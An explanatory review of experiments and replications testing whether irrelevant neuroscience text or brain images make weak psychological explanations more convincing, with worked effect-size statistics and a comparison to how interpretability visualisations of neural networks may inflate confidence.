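# Do neuroscience language and brain images make weak explanations more convincing? The experiments, their replications, and what they imply for pictures of neural networks

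## The claim and the ways it has been tested

Psychologists use the phrase "seductive allure" for the claim that a scientific-looking addition can raise readers' belief in an explanation without making the explanation any better. Most of the research concerns the brain. For example, an article might say that people forget names because names are hard to remember. This explanation is circular because it only restates the finding it should explain. The article might then add that a scan showed activity in the temporal lobe while volunteers tried to recall names. That may well be true, but it gives no reason why names should be harder to recall than faces. It is irrelevant neuroscience information, a statement about the brain that adds nothing to the logic of the explanation. If readers still find the longer version more satisfying, the mention of the brain has persuaded them without giving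 them a reason.

Two papers, both in print in 2008, made the claim famous. Weisberg and colleagues reported the effect for sentences about the brain, and McCabe and Castel (2007), in *Seeing is believing*, reported it for pictures of brain activity. In attempts to repeat these results, the sentences have mostly still raised ratings, but the pictures mostly have not. Researchers who study the insides of artificial neural networks have also started producing striking pictures, and some of them worry that these could make weak explanations more convincing too.

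### Why people suspected brain scans

Psychologists were calling brain imaging "seductive" in print by 1996, before the experiments, and in 2006 Paul Bloom wrote of its "seductive but deceptive grasp on our attentions". Most of this comment was about functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which newspapers covered enthusiastically. *fMRI in the public eye* (Racine, Bar-Ilan and Illes, 2005) gave the name neuro-realism to the way coverage of brain scans makes a phenomenon seem "uncritically real, objective or effective in the eyes of the public". *selling brain science neurorealism* (Bownds, 2007) repeated one of its examples, a Boston Globe report that high-fat foods activate reward centres in the brain. The headline, "Fat Really Does Bring Pleasure", presented the scan as proof that the pleasure was real.

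*The Appeal of the Brain in the Popular Press* (Beck, 2010) collects more cases. In one, the New York Times covered a study that compared blood flow in women's brains while they spoke in tongues and while they sang gospel music. Activity in the prefrontal cortex fell when they spoke in tongues, and the study's lead author told the newspaper it was amazing how the images supported the women's account that God was talking through them. Beck objects that the fall could have any number of causes. For example, unintelligible speech may place less demand on memory than song lyrics do. The scan showed only that two states which felt different to the women also differed in their brains.

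In *Brain Imaging: A Decade of Coverage in the Print Media*, Racine, Bar-Ilan and Illes read 132 articles on fMRI from 1994 to 2004. They classed 79% as uncritical in tone and found that 67% did not explain how the technique works. Specialist science and medical publications were less critical than the general press: 9% of their articles raised any scientific or ethical concern, against 32% in general newspapers and magazines. The 79% figure needs some care, since "uncritical" covered everything from enthusiasm to neutral reporting. More importantly, a count of articles cannot show how they affect readers. Beck conceded that nobody knew whether the story on speaking in tongues had convinced a single doubter. To find out, researchers had to show people the same text with and without the brain material and compare their judgments.

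### What a brain image is

Functional MRI tracks the balance of oxygenated and deoxygenated blood, which shifts with neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. It does not detect the firing of neurons. Software aligns and cleans the signal, then tests whether it differed in each voxel between two conditions that the researchers chose. The coloured patches in the picture mark the voxels that passed this test. A typical voxel measures 27 cubic millimetres and averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), a chapter that compares brain imaging with the study of AI models.

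Beck emphasizes the choice of conditions most, because reporters often leave it out and nobody can interpret the picture without it. An Australian news service reported that female voices activate the auditory part of the brain, while male voices activate an area at the back called the mind's eye. The study had compared male voices with female ones, so the lack of a highlighted patch in the auditory region for male voices meant only that they activated it less than female voices did.

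The finished picture still looks like a photograph. The philosopher Adina Roskies has argued that this likeness is misleading, and a commentary from the public radio station KNKX (2013) sums up the point by saying that a neuroimage depends on so much analysis and so many assumptions that it is arguably no closer to the brain than a bar graph. The bright patches may also leave out important activity. Scientific American points out that a small group of neurons that draws little blood may be as crucial as a larger group elsewhere and never show up.

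### Three separate questions

It is tempting to go straight from these facts to the conclusion that brain images fool people. That would run together three questions:

- Does the picture carry information that the reader would not otherwise have?
- Is that information valid, meaning that it reflects what the brain actually did?
- Does the picture move belief further than its information warrants?

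Only the question about belief concerns undue persuasion, and the other two can have any answer without settling it.

A brain image can make an argument more convincing by adding relevant information. An article might argue that two tasks use the same mental processes because both activate the temporal lobe, which is a large region. A picture showing that both tasks activate the same small spot within it adds information missing from the text. A reader who trusts the argument more after seeing that picture is reasoning well, so the higher rating is not a sign of seduction.

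The best-known example of a failure of validity is a 2009 study of a dead salmon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts how researchers put the fish in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ostensibly asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found voxels that significantly predicted the emotional situations, because it involved a great many tests with no correction for their number. A test with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, applied to 50,000 voxels of pure noise, will flag about 50 of them. The same result would have been just as false printed as a table of coordinates. The salmon study therefore shows that an analysis can produce a convincing result from noise, but not whether readers give coloured pictures more credit than tables, which they could do even when the pictures are valid.

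Experimenters need a standard for how much credit a picture deserves before they can tell whether readers give it too much. They usually make the added language or picture deliberately redundant or irrelevant, so it should not change a sensible reader's rating, and any rise counts as too much credit. This works only if the addition really is redundant or irrelevant, which critics have disputed for brain pictures. Experimenters can also give readers a test with right answers and compare their scores with their felt understanding, which is how well they think they understand something. If a picture raises felt understanding but not test scores, it has made readers overconfident, whatever it contains.

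### Ratings, designs and effect sizes

In most of the experiments on neuroscience language and brain images, people read a text and then rate it. Some experimenters ask how satisfying the explanation is (a satisfaction rating), and others ask how far the reader agrees with the conclusion or finds the reasoning sound (a credibility rating). These are different judgements, since a person can find an explanation satisfying while doubting it. The text effect is the rise in ratings caused by adding irrelevant neuroscience information in words. The image effect is the rise caused by adding a picture of brain activity to an otherwise identical text.

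In an invented experiment that illustrates the statistics, a hundred people read an article and rate its reasoning on a scale from 1 to 4. Fifty get a brain picture with the article and fifty do not. This is a between-subjects design because each person sees only one version. The mean rating is 2.8 in the group with the picture and 2.6 in the group without it. The raw effect is the difference between the two means, 0.2 points on the scale.

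A raw effect of 0.2 would be a good deal less impressive on a scale from 1 to 100. To compare studies with different scales, researchers divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average. If the standard deviation here is 0.8, the standardised effect, written *d*, is

$$d = \frac{2.8 - 2.6}{0.8} = 0.25$$

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With an effect of 0.25, the two groups' ratings overlap heavily. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the picture group would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the picture had no effect.

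Another hundred people would produce a somewhat different gap, and a confidence interval expresses how different it might be. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. In the example the interval is

$$0.2 \pm 1.96 \times 0.8 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{50} + \tfrac{1}{50}}$$

which runs from about −0.11 to 0.51. The data are compatible with no effect at all, and also with an effect more than twice the size of the one observed. With 500 people in each group, the same averages would give an interval from 0.10 to 0.30. This matters a great deal for experiments that "find no effect". If the interval is wide, such an experiment has shown very little; if it is narrow and close to zero, it has shown that any effect must be small.

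The experimenters could instead use a within-subjects design, giving all hundred people two articles, one with a picture and one without, and varying from person to person which article has the picture. This compares each person's ratings of the two articles, so the difference between generous and harsh raters no longer blurs the result, and the interval usually shrinks. But participants can see what varies. Some may guess what the experimenter hopes to find and rate the articles to match, while others may notice that the picture adds nothing and discount it. The between-subjects design is closer to ordinary reading, because someone reading a magazine sees only one version of an article and has nothing to compare it with. McCabe and Castel used both designs, so anyone who tries to repeat their work encounters this difference.

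### Pictures of neural networks

An artificial neural network is a very large set of simple numerical units, called neurons by analogy with the brain. A training procedure automatically adjusts the connections between them. Interpretability research, as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) define it, aims to explain a model's outputs and behaviour in a way humans can understand, based on the input and the model's internal structure. It produces interpretability claims, which are claims about what some part of a network represents or does. Researchers very often present these claims with pictures.

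The saliency map, one of the most familiar pictures of neural networks, is a heat map over an input, meant to show which parts drove the model's output. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives the example of an object-recognition network whose map might highlight a cat's ears. The viewer would conclude that the network recognises cats by their ears.

Other pictures show what activates a single neuron or a feature, which is a pattern of activity across many neurons that corresponds to one concept people can name. Researchers collect the images or passages of text that activate it most strongly, or have a computer generate an image that does so, and the viewer looks for what the examples have in common. Even a correct procedure can mislead. Leavitt and Morcos recount a thought experiment in which a neuron responds to random visual static, but the computed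 "optimal" image for it may be a plain grey square.

Pictures of circuits go further by showing how features feed into one another to produce an answer. Keller and Eisenmann describe such a graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model appears to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They call such graphs "strikingly descriptive and understandable", and add that people must do a lot of labelling and grouping by hand before a graph looks like that.

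Interpretability research resembles brain imaging in its methods as well as its pictures. In a technique called multi-voxel pattern analysis, neuroscientists train a simple classifier to tell from the activity of many voxels what a person is seeing or thinking about. Interpretability researchers train a classifier called a linear probe on a network's internal activity, which Keller and Eisenmann regard as essentially the same technique. One such probe distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy using activity from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, a small language model. A probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a simple probe for whether film reviews were positive or negative achieved non-trivial accuracy even on a language model whose weights were random.

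A brain scan shows averages over enormous numbers of cells, whereas an interpretability researcher can read the exact activity of every unit in a network. That ought to make pictures of networks better evidence. But the brain picture in a persuasion experiment is usually added to a text that already states the result, while a saliency map or circuit graph is often the main evidence for the claim. Readers are therefore right to give it some weight, which makes it harder to say how much is too much.

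In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos applied the old phrase to neural networks, listing the "seductive allure of visualization" among the obstacles to sound interpretability research. They argued that a vivid graphic can create a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful to the network. They could cite evidence that many saliency maps fail tests of validity, and experiments in which the maps gave people little or no help in predicting what a network would do. Much like the critics of brain scans before 2008, they made a plausible argument that the pictures themselves inflate confidence but offered no direct measurement of the effect. They also complained that many interpretability studies neglect controlled experiments on people.

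## Experiments that add irrelevant neuroscience text to explanations

Psychologists had been running controlled experiments on neuroscience text for more than a decade by the time Leavitt and Morcos wrote. The best known come from *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). Weisberg and colleagues wrote a good explanation and a circular one for each of 18 psychological phenomena, then made a second version of each explanation by adding irrelevant neuroscience information. Readers rated how satisfying they found an explanation on a scale from −3 to 3.

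### One phenomenon in four versions

One of the 18 phenomena is the "curse of knowledge". Researchers drew up a list of facts that about half of people know. They asked volunteers which of the facts they knew, and then what percentage of other people would know each one. Volunteers who knew a fact guessed too high. Someone who knew that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might say that 80% of people know it, when the right answer is 50%. In paraphrase, the four explanations were these:

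| | Good explanation | Circular explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Without neuroscience | People struggle to leave their own point of view, so they wrongly project their knowledge onto others. | People make more mistakes about what others know. They judge their own knowledge much better. |
| With neuroscience | Brain scans show that the curse comes from frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. People struggle to leave their own point of view, so they wrongly project their knowledge onto others. | Brain scans show that the curse comes from frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. People make more mistakes about what others know. They judge their own knowledge much better. |

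The good explanation gives a mechanism. If people project their own knowledge onto others, they would overestimate how many others know the facts they know. The circular explanation is only that people judge others' knowledge badly, which the experiment had already found, and it doesn't explain why their guesses are too high.

The sentence about the frontal lobe is the same in both columns. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor later wrote in *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018) that such sentences were irrelevant mainly because they restated part of the description in neuroscience terms. We already know from the description here that the volunteers judged their own knowledge, so we would expect circuits for self-knowledge to be active.

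This item may not be a perfectly clean test. A generous reader could take the mention of self-knowledge as a hint that people's own knowledge affects their judgements of others, which is roughly the good explanation. Some of the circular version's higher ratings would then be reasonable. An average over 18 phenomena is much less affected by such quirks than a result from one item.

### Novices, students and experts

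Weisberg and colleagues first tested 81 novices. Every novice read both good and circular explanations, with neuroscience text in all of them for one group and in none for the other.

Adding neuroscience raised the average satisfaction rating of the circular explanations from −0.73 to 0.16, which is from mildly unsatisfying to just above neutral. The average rating of the good explanations hardly changed, going from 0.86 to 0.90.

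This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of the neuroscience depended on the quality of the explanation. The gap between good and circular explanations shrank by more than half, from 1.59 points to 0.74. Weisberg and colleagues took this to mean that neuroscience masks the faults of a bad explanation, a more specific claim than that neuroscience makes any explanation more appealing.

They then tested 22 students from a cognitive neuroscience class, and had each student rate all four kinds of explanation because the group was so small. The neuroscience raised the students' ratings of circular explanations, as it had the novices', and taking the course made no difference. This suggests that a term of neuroscience does little to stop students from being swayed by irrelevant neuroscience, although a study of 22 people could have detected only a fairly large change. Learning how the brain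 works may also do little to help students spot circular explanations.

The 48 neuroscience experts responded differently. Adding neuroscience did not reliably change their ratings of circular explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones from 0.41 to −0.22. They may have noticed that the added sentence didn't help explain anything and marked the explanation down for it. It is less clear why they didn't also mark down the circular explanations. Perhaps those ratings had little room to fall because the explanations explained nothing to begin with.

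All three groups still rated good explanations above circular ones. Even among the novices, a circular explanation with neuroscience (0.16) scored well below a good one without it (0.86). The added text made non-experts more lenient towards explanations they would otherwise have found unsatisfying, but the experiments don't show that people prefer neuroscience language to a real explanation or can't tell good reasoning from bad.

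The versions with neuroscience were also longer, so readers might have preferred them for their length. Later experiments found that length alone does not account for the effect.

### Five repeats online

In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) tried to reproduce McCabe and Castel's result with brain pictures and found little or no effect. One possible explanation was that the public had become wary of neuroscience since 2008. If so, neuroscience text should have become less persuasive too, so they repeated the text experiment to check.

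They ran five experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, with 797 people in all. They used only circular explanations and a between-subjects design. The ratings below are on a 7-point scale with 4 as the midpoint:

| Experiment | People | Mean without neuroscience | Mean with neuroscience | Raw effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 4.20 | 4.36 | 0.16 (−0.18 to 0.50) |
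| 2 | 148 | 4.08 | 4.40 | 0.32 (0.00 to 0.64) |
| 3 | 157 | 4.17 | 4.50 | 0.33 (0.02 to 0.63) |
| 4 | 152 | 4.16 | 4.61 | 0.45 (0.14 to 0.76) |
| 5 | 219 | 4.18 | 4.58 | 0.40 (0.12 to 0.68) |

The neuroscience text raised the average rating in all five experiments. The first experiment found a difference of 0.16. Its interval included the effects that the other four experiments found, but zero was also well inside it, so someone might have called it a failed replication if Michael and colleagues had stopped there.

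Pooling the five experiments with the original result gave a raw effect of 0.40 points, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.57. That interval is well above zero, which suggests that the neuroscience text did make explanations more convincing, so growing public scepticism could not explain why the pictures had failed to do so.

The pooled figure includes the original experiment, whose effect of 0.89 was about twice as large as the largest of the repeats. The average of the five repeats alone, weighted by their precision, is about 0.34, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.48. The standard deviations in these experiments were close to 1, so the standardised effect is also about 0.34, which is between small and medium by the usual convention. If the ratings follow a bell curve, then about 60% of the time a random reader who saw the neuroscience would give a higher rating than a random reader who did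 not. The average of the repeats is probably a better guide to the size of the text effect than the 2008 figure of 0.89.

The online readers also rated circular explanations higher in general. On a 7-point scale that starts at 1, the 2008 novices' −0.73 for circular explanations without neuroscience becomes 3.27. The online readers gave such explanations between 4.08 and 4.20, roughly what the novices gave circular explanations with neuroscience. The novices had also read good explanations, which may have made the circular ones look worse by comparison. Readers who see only circular explanations can't make that comparison, so they would have less reason to rate them low.

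Michael and colleagues confirmed that neuroscience text makes circular explanations more satisfying. But they left out good explanations, so they couldn't test whether the text has no such effect on those, which must also be true if neuroscience works by masking faults.

### Fifteen years of a classroom exercise

The text effect on one of the original items, the curse of knowledge, looked quite different at the University of Göttingen. Julia Fischer has used this item in her lecture on good scientific practice there since 2008. Her second- and third-year biology and biochemistry students each receive one of the four explanations on a slip of paper, translated into German, and rate it from −2 to 2. Fischer and her co-authors report the results from 887 students up to 2022 in Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect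 in a classroom experiment*. They left out 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic moved the exercise online and students rated several explanations each.

The students rated the good explanation 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it. They rated the circular explanation −0.04 without neuroscience and 0.07 with it. The neuroscience made the good explanation less satisfying and barely changed the rating of the circular one, much as it had for the experts in 2008.

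Väth and colleagues give a second, conflicting set of classroom averages when they compare the exercise with their later online study. In this set, the good explanation averages 1.56 without neuroscience and 1.00 with it, and the circular one averages −0.33 and −0.40. The averages labeled as online are, in the same order, 0.89, 0.28, −0.04 and 0.07. Three of these four are identical to the classroom results given earlier, so the labels "classroom" and "online" were most likely swapped. The discrepancy matters little, because in either set of classroom figures neuroscience lowers the average for the good explanation by about 0.55 points and changes the average for the circular one by about a tenth of a point at most.

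The results varied so much from year to year that a single class could have supported almost any conclusion. The 2019 class, for example, had 48 students, which gave only about 12 ratings for each version of the explanation. The students' preference for the good explanation without neuroscience became clear only after about 400 had taken part. Väth and colleagues saw no steady trend over the years and attributed the variation mostly to chance.

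The exercise involved 887 students but tested only one phenomenon, the curse of knowledge. Science students may be harder to impress than the novices of 2008, or the curse of knowledge may be an unusual item. To find out which, Väth and colleagues returned to all 18 phenomena and recruited people with a wider range of backgrounds.

### What changes with expertise

Väth and colleagues preregistered their online study, filing their predictions and analysis plan before collecting the data. They recruited participants in German and English through social media, mailing lists and websites. Each participant read about four phenomena, each with a different kind of explanation, and rated the four explanations from −3 to 3. The researchers put the neuroscience in a separate sentence so that the wording of the explanation itself stayed the same with or without it.

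The researchers had planned to recruit 1,000 people but ran out of time, and collected 1,624 ratings from 430. Participants rated their own expertise on a six-level scale: no high school diploma (0), a high school diploma (1), a general university degree (2), a science degree (3), a doctorate in neuroscience or a related field (4), or a more senior academic post in such a field (5).

Väth and colleagues found that neuroscience raised ratings among people with less expertise, and that this effect shrank as expertise increased (p < 0.001). Their statistical model describes each effect by how far it shifts the log-odds of a higher rating. The coefficients they published give the text effect at each level of expertise:

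$$\text{text effect} = 0.326 - 0.446 \times \frac{\text{level} - 2.22}{1.45}$$

The fraction measures how far a person's level is from the average participant's, in standard deviations. For someone with a high school diploma (level 1), adding the irrelevant text has an effect of about 0.70, about the same as replacing a circular explanation with a good one in the model. Either change roughly doubles the odds of a higher rating. The text effect falls to about 0.39 for someone with a general university degree and 0.09 for someone with a science degree. At the highest level, it is about −0.53, so the neuroscience text lowers the ratings given by the most expert readers.

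These numbers are smoother than the data because the model assumes that the effect changes by the same amount at every step of the ladder. Only 37 people had no diploma, and 84 were on the top two levels. The ladder also mixes general education with knowledge of neuroscience. The text effect has faded by level 3, where people have a science degree but may not know any neuroscience, so perhaps practice in reading scientific explanations is what helps. The study can't settle this, since people at different levels may also differ in age, confidence or their reasons for answering a survey about science. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor had already examined expertise in more detail in 2019.

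The difference between ratings of good and circular explanations did not grow reliably with expertise, although Väth and colleagues had predicted that it would. Even some experts with years in academia gave circular explanations a 2 or a 3. Participants rated good explanations about the same as the 2008 novices had (an average of 0.89 versus 0.88), but they rated circular ones higher (0.20 versus −0.28).

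### Does neuroscience spare good explanations?

In the online study, the effect of the neuroscience text did not differ reliably between good and circular explanations, so the interaction from 2008 did not reappear. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) had already found that irrelevant neuroscience information made both kinds of explanation more appealing, in the first of four experiments with college students reported in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*.

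Failing to find an interaction is weaker evidence than failing to find a simple difference, because interactions usually take far more data to detect. Väth and colleagues also point to differences in design and statistics that might explain the disagreement with the 2008 study. Still, the college students showed the effect for good explanations too, so the idea that neuroscience specifically makes bad reasoning harder to notice looks much less secure than the basic text effect. The neuroscience text may just make psychological explanations in general slightly more attractive to non-experts.

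If an irrelevant neuroscience sentence raises the ratings of good and bad explanations equally, readers can still tell which of two explanations is better. But people usually read one explanation at a time and decide whether it is good enough, so they will accept more bad explanations when the sentence is added.

The choice of phenomena also matters. In the online study, the average rating varied about as much across the 18 phenomena as between good and circular explanations. In log-odds, the phenomena ranged from 0.91 below the overall average to 0.84 above it, while the effect of a good explanation was roughly 0.7. Weisberg and colleagues had reported that people responded consistently across the items (Cronbach's alpha of 0.79). The two findings are compatible because alpha measures whether people who rate one item highly tend to rate the others highly too, and it can be high even when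 everybody finds some items much more satisfying than others.

This makes it risky to draw conclusions from one phenomenon, as the classroom exercise has to. In the online study, participants on levels 2 to 4 ranked the explanations of the curse of knowledge in the same order as the students had, with the good explanation without neuroscience on top. This evidence is weak, because no version of any item got more than 32 ratings, but it suggests that the classroom result was partly due to the item and not just the students.

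### Recent failures of the broader effect

The newest replications also test explanations from other sciences. In 2016, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor reported that people prefer these explanations too when they contain irrelevant reductive information, meaning information from a more basic science, such as chemistry jargon in an explanation of something biological. If this holds, the appeal of neuroscience in psychology is one case of a general preference for reductive information.

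Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, could not reproduce the broader effect in three preregistered online experiments, using materials and procedures that were similar to the original ones and in some cases identical. In an earlier conference report on the project, *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes*, Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues (2023) found no difference between politicised and apolitical topics, or between conservative and liberal participants. So the effect doesn't seem to have been present for just one kind of topic or participant and missed in the overall results.

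A student project had also failed to reproduce the 2016 result, according to FORRT's replication database entry for that paper, *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*. The project, which Boyce and colleagues published in 2023, found no significant effect of reductive information (p = 0.376). But it also found no significant preference for good explanations over bad ones (p = 0.062), although that preference had been a particularly strong result in the original. The project may therefore not have been sensitive enough to detect a subtler effect, which makes its failure weaker evidence than the three preregistered failures.

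Wilson and colleagues suggest that such effects may be weaker than people thought and may be changing over time. But the online study by Väth and colleagues, published within weeks of theirs, still found that neuroscience raised ratings among people with less expertise, which is hard to reconcile with a general decline. Statements about the brain may impress people in a way that chemistry jargon does not, or the two teams may have recruited different kinds of readers. The evidence for the text effect is strongest for psychological explanations and readers without scientific training, so other technical-sounding additions, or additions to other kinds of explanations, may not work as well.

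## Experiments on why the text persuades

A sentence about the frontal lobe makes an explanation longer, adds technical words, brings in an admired science and mentions a physical organ. Readers might like any of these features. Which one they like affects how far the effect should extend to text about subjects other than the brain. If readers simply prefer longer explanations, any padding should work, but if they think that the brain in particular explains the mind, technical padding on another subject might have no effect.

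### Length, grammar and jargon

In *Critiquing a Classic* (2009), the blogger Neuroskeptic raised the simplest objection, that the neuroscience versions in the 2008 paper were longer. They also gave two explanations, one psychological and one neural, and this complexity might have impressed readers. Neuroskeptic suggested a "double psychology" condition, in which the extra words would be psychological too. Without it, the 2008 paper had shown only that people prefer longer explanations with more jargon.

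Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, ran something close to this test. They took four of the original 18 phenomena and wrote short and long explanations of each, with and without neuroscience. To lengthen the explanations without neuroscience, they added psychological wording that explained nothing. To shorten the ones with neuroscience, they trimmed the text until it matched the short explanations without it. Each participant saw only one combination of length and neuroscience, with a random mix of good and circular explanations, and gave satisfaction ratings from −3 to 3. The abstract gives the sample as 322 people, but the groups in the method section add up to 381. (The other two studies in the paper have smaller mismatches of the same kind, and the figures below are from the method sections.)

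| | Mean with | Mean without | Raw effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Extra length | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| A good explanation instead of a circular one | 0.58 | −0.13 | 0.71 |

Length and neuroscience each raised the ratings independently. Neuroskeptic was therefore right that length matters, but it explains only part of the effect. In the 2008 materials the two effects would have added up, and by these figures length would have accounted for about half of the combined difference. This estimate is rough because it rests on four phenomena, but it suggests that experiments without a control for length exaggerate the appeal of neuroscience.

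Fernandez-Duque and colleagues noticed a less obvious problem with the grammar of the explanations. Without neuroscience, the circular explanation of the curse of knowledge said that the curse happens *because* people make more mistakes about what others know. The restatement came straight after "because", where it is easy to spot. In the version with neuroscience, the curse happens because of circuits in the frontal lobe, and the restatement follows in a separate sentence. Readers may have missed the circularity just because the sentence was split. This would also explain why neuroscience raised the ratings of circular explanations in 2008 but not of good ones, which had no circularity to hide.

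Fernandez-Duque and colleagues therefore left the explanations intact and added the neuroscience at the end. The 91 students in their first experiment still rated explanations with neuroscience 0.88 points higher on a seven-point scale, whether the explanation was good or circular. Grammar can't account for that difference, though it remains a plausible reason for the odd pattern in 2008.

Jargon did not seem to matter much either. In another study, Weisberg and colleagues randomly assigned 170 people to read explanations with either plain phrases such as "brain scans" and "visual area" or specific terms such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". Both groups gave an average rating of about 0.29, compared with −0.03 for explanations without any neuroscience. The −0.03 came from participants in the earlier study of length, so the researchers had not randomly assigned people between that group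 and the other two. This does not affect the test of jargon, which compares only the plain and technical versions.

### Prestige, or the brain in particular

Some readers openly treat a mention of the brain as a sign of quality. Weisberg and colleagues showed 260 people a good explanation beside a circular one and asked which was more satisfying, or whether they were equal, and why. One participant liked an explanation that "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts". When participants mentioned the brain in their reasons, they counted it in the explanation's favour 84% of the time. A minority were scathing, including an online worker who dismissed the "mumbo jumbo about the frontal lobes".

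People picked the good explanation 63.5% of the time when neither explanation contained neuroscience and 72.0% of the time when both did. This fell to 51.7% when only the circular explanation contained it. Undergraduates accounted for most of the drop. Online workers did not do reliably worse in this case than when neither explanation contained neuroscience.

Readers may give any explanation some extra credit for mentioning the brain. This fits the results better than Weisberg and colleagues' reading of the fall as a sign that neuroscience disguises bad explanations. If neuroscience made circularity harder to see, people should also have done worse when both explanations contained neuroscience, but they did not. Extra credit would cancel out when both explanations received it.

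Readers might be persuaded by any prestigious science, not just neuroscience, so Fernandez-Duque and colleagues also tested sentences from other fields. A student reading about the curse of knowledge might be told that self-knowledge engages circuits in the frontal lobes, that it develops jointly in people raised in interdependent societies, or that it is linked to epigenetic changes in DNA. None of these explains why people overestimate what others know. The "hard science" sentences came from genetics, biology, biochemistry, mathematics, physics and computer science. The experiment was within-subjects, with each student seeing every kind of added sentence.

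| Experiment | Students | Neuroscience minus no addition | Neuroscience minus social science | Neuroscience minus hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 0.88 | not tested | not tested |
| 2 | 90 | 0.48 | 0.31 | not tested |
| 3 | 96 | not tested | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 108 | not tested | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Explanations with neuroscience were rated higher in every comparison. The fourth experiment repeated the third online at a different university and again found an advantage over hard science, which makes that advantage less likely to be due to chance. In the second experiment, adding social-science sentences raised ratings by only 0.18 points, which was not statistically reliable, so making an explanation longer was not enough by itself to make it more convincing.

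The students did see the hard sciences as more impressive than the social sciences. They rated nine disciplines for rigour, prestige and the gap in knowledge between experts and ordinary people. Neuroscience ranked first, followed by the other natural sciences, and sociology, anthropology and political science ranked last. If prestige explained the text effect, the hard-science sentences should have scored clearly higher than the social-science ones. They scored 0.20 points higher in the third experiment and 0.07 lower in the fourth.

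To check whether the hard-science sentences were simply worse, the researchers asked 39 other students to rate the added sentences on their own, according to whether they could appear in a textbook or academic publication. The hard-science sentences averaged 5.03 out of 7, the neuroscience ones 4.57 and the social-science ones 4.36. The hard-science sentences were therefore not less credible on their own, but they could still have looked out of place after particular explanations. The one for an item on religious beliefs was about quantum mechanics, and another described the mathematics behind a video the participants had watched. The neuroscience sentences for the same two items mentioned brain areas for abstract thinking and for processing visual motion, which at least sound connected to the topic. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues accept that relevance may explain part of the difference.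 They argue that people regard the brain as the engine of the mind, so they find a brain sentence more relevant to a psychological finding than one about DNA.

The effect fell from 0.88 in the first experiment to 0.48 in the second. Between the two, the researchers reworded the neuroscience so that no sentence would have any explanatory power. In an item about attention, for example, they cut a remark that certain frontal areas were known to mediate attention. Some of the 0.88 could therefore have been a sensible response to real hints in the text. But the researchers also changed the layout and tested different students, so the rewording may not have caused the drop.

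### The next science down

Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor suggest that the text effect comes from a general preference for reductive information, meaning information from a more fundamental science, which they reported in 2016. On this account, neuroscience appeals to readers of psychology simply because it is the next more fundamental science. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* describes the experiment, which ordered six sciences from least to most fundamental: social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. Participants read good or bad explanations of phenomena from all six, with or without irrelevant reductive information from the next science in the order. Adding this information raised ratings across the sciences, and adding neuroscience to psychology explanations raised them somewhat more.

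Fernandez-Duque and colleagues had concluded instead that the effect is specific to neuroscience. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the two teams added different information. Hopkins and colleagues always added information from the next more fundamental science. Fernandez-Duque's hard-science sentences skipped neuroscience and explained psychology with genetics, biochemistry or physics. Both sets of results make sense if people like information from the next more fundamental science but lose interest when it comes from sciences further down.

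Some evidence suggests that people do think this way. For the 2018 paper on explanatory preferences, Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor asked 82 people to choose any number of methods that would help to answer questions from five sciences. Each science had one method, such as "analyzing neural activity" for neuroscience and "analyzing tissue samples" for biology. Participants chose the method from the science one step down on 54% of the trials where there was one, the method from two steps down on 21% and the method from three steps down on 4%. Nobody chose tissue samples for a question in psychology, and a student who sees no use for them there is unlikely to be impressed by a sentence about gene expression.

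But the same people showed no general preference for reduction. When they had to choose the single best method, they picked one from the phenomenon's own science 58% of the time and one from a more basic science 39% of the time. They also didn't show the low regard for psychology that one might expect if neuroscience appeals by making a doubtful field look more scientific. When they could choose several methods, they selected the psychological one most often across all the questions.

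The ratings experiments can't show whether readers favor explanations that refer to the next more basic science or give special weight to the brain. Both accounts make the same prediction for psychology, because neuroscience is both the next more basic science and the science of the brain. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues also didn't rule out an effect of hard-science sentences, because the two experiments that used them had no condition without an addition. In the second experiment, explanations with social-science sentences were rated 0.18 points higher than those with no addition. In later experiments, explanations with hard-science sentences were rated between 0.07 points lower and 0.20 points higher than those with social-science sentences. Adding these differences would put hard science 0.11 to 0.38 points above no addition. This estimate is crude because it combines results from different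 groups of students, but other sciences could still have a weaker effect than neuroscience.

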